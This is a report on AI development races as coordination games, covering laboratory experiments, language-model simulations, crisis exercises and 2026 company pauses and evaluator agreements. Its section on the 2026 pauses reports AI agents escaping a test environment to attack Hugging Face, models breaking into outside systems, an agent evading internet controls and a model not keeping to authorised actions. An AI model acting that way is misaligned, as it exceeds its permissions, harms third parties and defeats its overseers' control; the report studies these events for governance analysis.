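In the effort game, the worst result is a low payout. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), players could lose money they had already been given. They played in groups of six, and each player received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which had to reach €120 by the end. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had left, depending on the version of the game.

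An equal share of the cost is €20, which leaves each player with €20. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep €4 in the 90% version, €20 in the 50% version and €36 in the 10% version. A group therefore clearly gains by reaching the target only in the 90% version. Even in that version, only about half the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later used the same set-up as its baseline.

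The players in that game could not discuss who would pay. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a version at the University of Western Australia in which players could. Before the first and sixth rounds, each player made a nonbinding proposal for the group's total and a nonbinding pledge of their own. When the target was known to be $120 and missing it meant losing 90% of any remaining money, nine groups out of ten succeeded. The two studies used different people in different countries, so this comparison alone can't prove that the pledges made the difference.

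A study by Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, compared games with and without pledges. For the first three rounds, the software made three poor players give the maximum and three rich players give nothing. Without pledges, the rich went on giving much less than the poor. With pledges, the rich could offer to make up the difference, the poor tended to believe them, and groups were much more likely to avoid the loss. Leading and lagging AI developers would also have to agree on unequal burdens, though the rich players in the experiment could not use their money to pull further ahead.

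*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures. The benefit came from cooperative players, who were less inclined to give up when their group fell behind its target. True free riders ignored the messages. Talk therefore seems to help mainly one of the kinds of users Ostrom and colleagues describe, those who cooperate if others will.

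Milinski and colleagues also tried an interim target halfway through the game, according to Hurlstone and colleagues. Contributions rose towards it, dropped sharply once it had passed, and then rose again. Slightly more groups reached the final target than in games without an interim one. Therefore, splitting a large bargain into stages, as Jervis suggested, seems to help a little, but people may relax after each stage.

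### When nobody knows the limit

In Barrett's theory, fear of a catastrophe can sustain an agreement if everyone knows the threshold for it, but not if the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in forty groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. The students first proposed a group total and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

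In one version, the students knew that the group needed 150 chips. Each student's share was 15 chips, which cost €6 in total. This version was a stag hunt, because a student who bought none while the others bought 15 each would save €6 but lose €15.

In another version, the required number could be anything from 100 to 200. Once everyone has bought all ten cheap chips, one more chip costs its buyer €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Including the usual €0.05, that is worth €0.20 to each student, or €2 to the group. The students are now in a prisoner's dilemma, because buying the chip benefits the group but leaves the buyer worse off. Two further versions also made the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

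| What was uncertain | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Both games used the same kind of students, who were free to break their pledges. When students knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged slightly more on average, but 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, students who knew the threshold gave more weight to trust. This trust was largely a result of the payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that these students could see the others had a strong reason to keep their word.

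Even when the threshold was known, one person could make a group fail. In both groups that failed, one person bought far fewer chips than expected, so 2 of the 200 students caused twenty people to lose €15 each.

The theory also wrongly predicted that students who didn't know the threshold would buy no chips. Most bought some, and the most common choice was to buy all ten of the cheap ones. They were willing to make a small sacrifice for the group but not a large one. AI developers might likewise adopt easy precautions without any agreement and still refuse to slow down.

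In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range step by step. With the payoffs above, a student gains by buying an extra €1 chip only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Hurlstone and colleagues report that no group avoided catastrophe when the range was 20 or 30 chips wide, but 40% did when it was 10. Behaviour therefore changed near the predicted width, though the success rate with the 10-chip range was still only half the 80% rate under certainty.

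Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the comparison over ten rounds. Nine groups out of ten gave $120 when they knew that was the threshold, but only three out of ten did when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, with an average of $120. The researchers calculate that a group facing this uncertainty does best as a whole by giving about $107, so $120 is the wrong standard for it. The uncertain groups gave $101 on average, while players looking only after themselves would have given about $11 between them. These groups therefore cooperated almost fully, perhaps because they could watch each other for ten rounds, but giving $101 still left a 58% chance of catastrophe.

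Halfway through, other groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. When it narrowed to $84–156, four groups out of ten gave at least $120. When it narrowed to $108–132, seven did, but with so few groups the difference from three out of ten could be chance. Only two of those ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe, although each player would have paid only $2 more than an equal share of $120. If AI developers behaved similarly, a test that showed roughly where the danger began would make them more careful, but they would tend to stop near the middle of the estimated range instead of at its safe end.

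### From volunteers to companies and states

These designs differ a great deal, but their results fit together. People cooperate more than pure self-interest would suggest, and they respond to what others do. Larger losses don't reliably make them careful. Non-binding promises work well when nobody gains much by breaking them, and badly when everyone does. This last result has the strongest evidence, because Barrett and Dannenberg changed the payoffs while keeping the task, the kind of participant and the opportunity to talk the same.

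The frequencies in these experiments can't be used to predict how often a company would skip a safety test. Strangers on Prolific chose Unsafe 56% of the time, but they were racing for £2. A comparison between two versions of a game is more likely to hold elsewhere, since the small stakes and the players' inexperience affect both versions. But even a comparison can fail if the new setting changes what matters to the players. A student who loses €15 still goes home with money, while a company that falls behind may go bankrupt and a government may fear for its survival, so either might break a promise that a student would keep.

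Companies and states also decide through boards, investors, generals and voters. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came a step closer to this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Its main result was that extortionate strategies dominated. An extortionate player contributes less than the others, but enough to make it worth their while to keep contributing. If countries bargain this way, an agreement may hold even if it is quite unfair.

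Some features of these experiments make cooperation harder than it would be in reality. The players are anonymous strangers who will probably never meet again, whereas the heads of AI companies know each other and expect to deal with each other for years. Other features make cooperation easier, because players see exactly what everyone has done and know the size of the loss and the location of the threshold, or at least the range of each. AI developers lack most of this information.

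None of these experiments combines a prize for coming first with a loss for everyone, which is their largest gap. Fernández Domingos and Han's race could combine them if each player held an extra 100 units and a setback to the winner took everything from both players. Without the extra money, extending the setback to the loser would change little, because a careful loser has only about 5 units to lose. If players had to choose Safe or Unsafe once for the whole race, and a single draw decided the setback, the version with a 10% maximum risk would be a prisoner's dilemma. The 60% version would be a stag hunt in which a player would need to be only 26% sure that its rival would choose Safe to justify choosing Safe too. Experimenters could then offer promises in some races and inspections in others to see which restrained people in each game.

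## Language-model simulations and crisis exercises

Experiments with volunteers are slow and expensive, and presidents and chief executives don't take part, so researchers have tried two substitutes. Some have language models play the games, which is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. Others ask people who know the field to act out a whole race, playing the roles of governments and companies.

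### Seven models race for a prize

Pham and colleagues had language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people, with the same payoffs, prize and setback risks. Seven models each played against copies of themselves: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano (both small), three models from Google's Gemini Flash line, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The paper reports how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum setback risk, based on ten races per level. The first row of the table shows the human results.

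| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to the risk much more than people did, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall in the first five rounds, which implies that it almost never did so at 60% risk either.

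These are the best choices for two identical players, since the race is a deadlock at 10% and a stag hunt at the higher risks. At those higher risks, Opus 5 also avoided the small breach that makes this game resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

It is unknown whether Opus 5 calculated any of this, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Under identical rules, it chose Unsafe about a third of the time in some versions of the story and never in others.

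A model can match the human average without behaving like people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time in the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people. But the rival's last move, the best predictor of people's next choice, barely predicted GPT-5.4-nano's. Of the seven models, only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly resembled people in this respect.

People also differed from each other far more than copies of a model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A hundred runs of one model are therefore closer to one player playing a hundred times than to a hundred companies.

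Changing a short description of the company's executive from the most cautious of six types to the boldest raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk, by contrast, had made almost no difference to their choices.

Only the two small OpenAI models played races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results are weak evidence on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs also change with the number of companies. By the paper's formula, when everyone chooses Safe in a round, each company gains 1 unit if there are two companies but loses 0.2 if there are five, because they split the same market and each still pays the full cost of precautions.

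As in the human version, a setback harms only the winner, so none of these races contains a shared catastrophe.

### The same payoffs with and without a story

Cobben and colleagues include disasters that harm both sides. They started from a public database of about 1,600 AI risks and had the language model GPT-5.1 pick out the 604 that involve several parties with a strategic choice. GPT-5.1 also judged which of six standard games could describe each risk. They told it to be generous, and it matched the average risk to three games. So a description of a danger usually isn't enough to identify which game the parties are in, because it leaves out how much each would gain or lose.

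GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario for each pairing of a risk with a game, and 1,535 scenarios passed the quality checks. In one prisoner's dilemma, the safety heads of two AI companies each decide whether to enforce strict safeguards against misuse or quietly loosen them. Fifteen models read each scenario from both sides and recommended an action for each player. An outcome counted as socially good if the two recommended actions gave the highest total payoff. In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual restraint.

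| Model | Good outcomes, stag hunt | Good outcomes, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 | 57% | 47% |

An adviser that cared only about its client would never recommend restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but might well do so in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to this pattern. Five of the fifteen models reach mutual restraint more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, although in theory it should be harder to reach there.

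This makes sense if those models count the rival's payoff as well as the client's. In the first payoff table in this report's opening section, the two sides' payoffs total 6 if both show restraint, 5 if only one races and 4 if both race. An adviser that maximised the total would recommend restraint whatever the other side did, so for that adviser the prisoner's dilemma is a game of harmony. The stag hunt would still be a stag hunt for the same adviser. With Skyrms's payoffs, the totals are 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if only one does and 6 if neither does, so the adviser should recommend hunting hare if it expects the other hunter to do so.

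Cobben and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation. They used another language model to classify the written reasoning of four models, and found that concern for everyone's welfare was more common before good outcomes, while maximising the client's payoff was more common before bad ones. Another possible cause is that GPT-5.1's instructions for writing stag hunts described the cooperative choice as "risky" and the alternative as "safe", and a cautious model may prefer whatever looks safe.

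The story has a large effect, even when the incentives stay the same. When the researchers added the numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios, the rate of good outcomes fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose mutual racing about 91% of the time. Much of the restraint in the table therefore depends on the model recognising that people could get hurt.

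The researchers also tried adding a solution to the scenario, such as an exchange of messages, a binding contract or a neutral mediator who privately advises both sides. Across six models and all the games, the mediator raised the rate of good outcomes by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, contracts and messages made outcomes worse, raising crashes from 6% of cases to 38% and 26% respectively. Models told that the other side would swerve often drove straight. That is the best reply to a rival that will swerve, but both sides had been told the same thing. The models only read a paragraph saying that a mediator or contract existed, so the results don't show that a real mediator would succeed where a real contract would fail.

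### Stand-ins or advisers

Neither study helps much in predicting what companies and states will do. A one-line description of an executive can make a careful model act recklessly, and companies give their staff much longer instructions. The models also don't answer to shareholders or voters, and they lose nothing if they choose badly.

The results are more relevant to what happens when leaders ask such models for advice, which is the role Cobben and colleagues gave them. In one of their scenarios, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating. If each government had consulted a different one of these models, the one that followed Opus would have received S, the worst payoff in the game. When Cobben and colleagues paired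 different models, good outcomes were 6 points rarer on average than when a model was paired with itself, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

Governments that noticed this might switch to advisers that recommend racing, much as developers in Han and colleagues' model copy whatever has worked for others. In a stag hunt, however, sharing an adviser could help. Two governments that both consulted Gemini 3 Flash would have reached mutual restraint in 85% of the stag hunts, and knowing that the rival used the same model might give each some of the confidence it needed to hold back. But neither could see what instructions the other had given the model, and the experiment with executives suggests that the instructions can matter more than the choice of model.

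These findings could change with the next model release. Two of the fifteen models became unavailable before Cobben and colleagues could rerun them. Both studies also cover only isolated games, rather than a model advising the same government for years.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Crisis exercises give the players more to do. In Intelligence Rising, usually eight to twelve people form four teams, typically the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team can take up to two policy actions that it invents, and it divides its research effort among AI projects, secretly if it chooses. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and when a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether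 it is safe. Each team has its own victory conditions, but all the teams can also lose together.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Three kinds of race appeared in the games. In most games, states competed through companies, which they funded, bought from or partnered with. In a large minority, states raced directly, usually after taking over their companies. Companies also raced by themselves when governments did not intervene. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events.

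Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the final system jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. Negotiations that began late, when there was already a likely winner, generally failed to produce terms both states could accept.

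Games tended to end better after cooperation between states, early recognition of the danger, trust built over many turns and treaties with strict verification. Pausing before the most advanced systems were within reach also helped. Yet no team in the 43 games delayed deploying its finished system because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered almost every deploying team that choice.

This contrast fits the theory of repeated games, which predicts that restraint is easiest to sustain early and hardest in the last round. But the end is easier to foresee in an exercise than in reality. The games averaged between four and five hours, so players could tell when the last turn was coming, and several teams often finished their systems on that turn.

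In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The possibility of attack evidently hadn't deterred the leader in the way Hendrycks and colleagues hope, although players had only an afternoon to learn what their rivals would tolerate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good ending often requires an agreement that whoever wins will leave the other side's system of government alone. Such an agreement would raise S, but they have no answer for what would stop the winner from breaking its word.

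The cheating could come from a stag hunt as easily as from the prisoner's dilemma it resembles. A team may have cheated because it wanted to win or because it expected the others to cheat, and the paper doesn't distinguish between these motives. Facilitators could find out by asking each team, before it answers, whether it would comply if it were certain that all the others would.

### What the designers and players brought with them

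The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper with one colleague, who led the sessions in which the three pooled their memories of the games. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most findings are reported as "often" or "in quite a few games", without a count, so readers cannot tell how many treaties the players signed or how many survived. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

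Some findings are partly products of the rules. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and had companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments were usually too slow. The rules also give a team a better chance of a good ending if it does more safety research.

The exercises also had no controls, since nobody randomly assigned groups to play the same scenario with or without inspections. Groups that built trust may have been more cautious from the start, and so might have done well without a treaty. The language-model studies are much stronger in this respect because researchers can change one sentence and run everything again.

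The players never delayed a dangerous system, and their backgrounds probably make this result more convincing. Most knew more about AI than the general public, and many worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The five conference games all took place at events of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is widespread. One would expect such people to be unusually willing to delay a dangerous system. However, they may also have wanted to see how the story ended, which they could do in a game without real consequences.

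The choice of players seriously weakens other results. The facilitators report that China's leaders in the games took safety at least as seriously as America's. They also say they became more accepting of a Chinese victory over the years. But the participants were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, and about half of the games were in Britain. Even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one, so the players' portrayal of the Chinese government is very weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

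## How AI companies behave under competition

The players in those exercises only pretended to run companies. Real companies have raced for years, but that doesn't show which game they are in, because a company that would race whatever its rivals did behaves the same as one that races only because it expects its rivals to race. The difference appears only when a rival holds back or credibly offers to. That rarely happened before 2026. That year, companies paused training, shelved a planned model, offered to slow down together and let outsiders in to observe. These events provide some evidence, though most of it fits more than one game.

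### Researchers, customers and short leads

Companies pay a great deal for the few people who can build leading systems. In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several of them that summer, though one denied getting that much. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. More recently, the blogger thezvi relays a report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

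A company that races can also lose staff. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for slower development after researchers had left the company and voiced fears about AI's threat to human existence. Some caution may therefore help a company compete for scarce talent, if enough of these people care about it.

The two leading companies also have similar revenue. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September 2026. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning. It has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to go public, with talk of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

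Investors share in these gains, and some have backed more than one company in the race. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic, so it would still get something if Anthropic won. This works like the shared prize in the earlier example, but only for Alphabet.

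The top AI companies don't stay ahead of each other for long. On an index from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with 53 points on 7 September 2026. Three weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI and Anthropic may keep their lead over everyone else for longer. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with them.

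Short leads make a single win worth less, which lowers the temptation to race alone (T) and makes a stag hunt more likely. But they also mean that the leaders are nearly level, which is when one-shot models predict the least caution. Leads may not stay short, either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If a lead speeds up the leader's research, an advantage of a few weeks could grow until nobody can catch up, and the temptation to race alone would grow with it.

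### Safety promises with an exit

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

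The protection that last condition gives depends on how much danger one more racer adds. If each racer adds some, OpenAI would have to keep most of its safeguards. But if one careless developer is enough to create all the danger, a second adds none, and the condition is easy to meet. The clause therefore lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in the same case where L dropped out of the earlier comparison between racing and pausing.

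In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had already said in a footnote added in October 2024 that it might lower its requirements if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, taking only as much precaution as its lead allows. When leads among the top companies last for weeks, a company that pauses only when it has a significant lead may never pause.

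An unconditional promise to pause is the right policy only in a harmony game, and neither company's policy now includes one. Their exit clauses don't show which of the other games each company thinks it is in. A company in a stag hunt needs such a clause to protect it from S, the payoff for holding back while others race. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want one, but for a worse reason, since it could use the clause to relax its rules and blame a rival. If a company tightened its rules again after its rivals tightened theirs, that would be better evidence that it thinks it is in a stag hunt.

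### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on Astra, and slowed other development.

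The main training pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems during its own tests, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet controls. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to authorised actions in internal tests.

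*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, a company that pauses for two weeks while a rival continues falls about 8% behind in task length. If it paused for a year, the rival's AI could complete tasks eight times as long. Amodei hopes that slowing down could add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. The pauses of 2026 were therefore real but small sacrifices, and they are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a large one.

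Rivals kept releasing models after OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. On 19 August, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he cited nearly weekly releases as evidence.

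None of this proves that anyone exploited OpenAI's pause. Companies prepare a release for months, so Anthropic would probably have released both models anyway. Outsiders can't tell for some time whether a rival is ignoring a pause or taking advantage of it, and they seldom see the clearest sign of exploitation, which would be a decision to start training sooner or skip tests. But Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and it took first place in the index. The release broke no promise, because he had said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, but it may have made competitors trust Anthropic less.

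The companies also had selfish reasons to pause. A developer whose agents attack other businesses can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. These losses to the company work like the charge on racing in the earlier example with L = 20, where a charge above 3.25 made pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. While the fault lasts, the company is in a harmony game, so it pauses without needing anyone's agreement and resumes once it trusts its systems again.

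That account fits the order of events, since each pause followed trouble with the company's own models. The pauses can still protect others, because an agent that can't escape can't hurt them. But if the account is right, there is little reason to expect a company to pause when the danger comes from elsewhere or from the race as a whole. Amodei asked for more when he wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

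### An offer to slow down together

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead observes that a market leader was saying it would halt its most lucrative work on that condition. The Institute said Anthropic wouldn't stop alone because a solo pause "would change who the front-runner is", and everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

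A player in a stag hunt would rank the outcomes this way, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make the same statement, since it benefits when a rival pauses. Anthropic also gave up nothing by making the offer as long as nobody could check compliance.

Past refusals are just as hard to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks that none could be confident the others would follow, as in a stag hunt. But the companies would also have ignored the letter in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei suggests that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. If he is right, the companies were closer to deadlock at the time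 and have since moved out of it.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Its title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July. Besides the acceleration of AI research, he gives the Hugging Face incident as a reason to act now, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
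2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators are modeled on bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for others. An agreement on speed is harder to design. According to Holland & Knight, it could limit the computing power companies use, the kinds of training runs they conduct, or the use of AI to improve AI. It could also set checkpoints, so that if a model could break into software by itself at a certain rate, it would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer went further.

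Altman agreed the same day and pledged that OpenAI would take embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. He implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the competitors and so profits whoever wins, later joined Meta and the others in signing the voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company can keep these promises without slowing development.

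Support for pacing counts for more when it comes from a company that is behind, because the leader would give up least if a slowdown froze the current order. Karpf makes the same point about Anthropic, noting that the company calling for restraint is winning. Altman's agreement is therefore somewhat better evidence than Amodei's proposal, and Zuckerberg's reluctance is what one would expect from a company that still hopes to catch up. Musk's and Hassabis's support is surprising, but at that stage they had only made statements.

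### Who gets to look inside

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the two companies tested each other's public models in August 2025 and published the results. Each switched off some safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were at least as well aligned as its own, and that two others showed some worrying behaviour, especially when users tried to misuse them. The exchange was an easy way for the rivals to begin cooperating, but it did not reveal to either company what the other was building in secret.

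Anthropic had carried out much of its 2026 pledge by mid-October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question those redactions. The company's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

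OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table follows thezvi's account of them.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
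| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Thezvi considers the four evaluators serious organisations with useful work to do, but concludes that their agreements with OpenAI fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of the proposal. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge. It may still broaden the agreements, since it intends to give Transluce more access in early 2027.

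A dispute over three dismissals makes the agreements harder to trust. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident. According to CNBC, the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. All three have since said the new arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They may well resent OpenAI, but they know from experience what an evaluator needs to see.

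Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing suggests that an evaluator could help rivals trust each other to slow down, by shortening the time in which a company can hide a new model. But this works only if the evaluator is allowed to report what it sees. Transluce can't publish results on internal models, and the agreements, as the companies describe them, concern dangerous behaviour rather than speed. The companies also haven't agreed on a speed for anyone to check. A company that meant to keep racing could therefore accept most of these arrangements without giving up much, so they are only somewhat better evidence of good intentions than a promise would be. Anthropic's agreement with METR is the strongest evidence, because METR can publish findings that embarrass the company.

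Another weak point is the evaluators' independence, because the companies choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

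Even with full access, evaluators would struggle to determine whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as researchers move from testing single models to testing groups of agents. An evaluator can therefore be much more confident that a company ran its tests than that its model is safe. Limits on computing power or training runs would be easier to check than a model's safety.

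### The charge of forming a cartel

Critics see the September proposals as rivals agreeing to compete less. Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption from antitrust (competition) law at the same time, because the rules would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let established companies cooperate. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

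The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only rich companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation, and that the evaluators have ties to Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Tom's Guide describes the $1 billion as the minimum each company expects to invest in AI safety.

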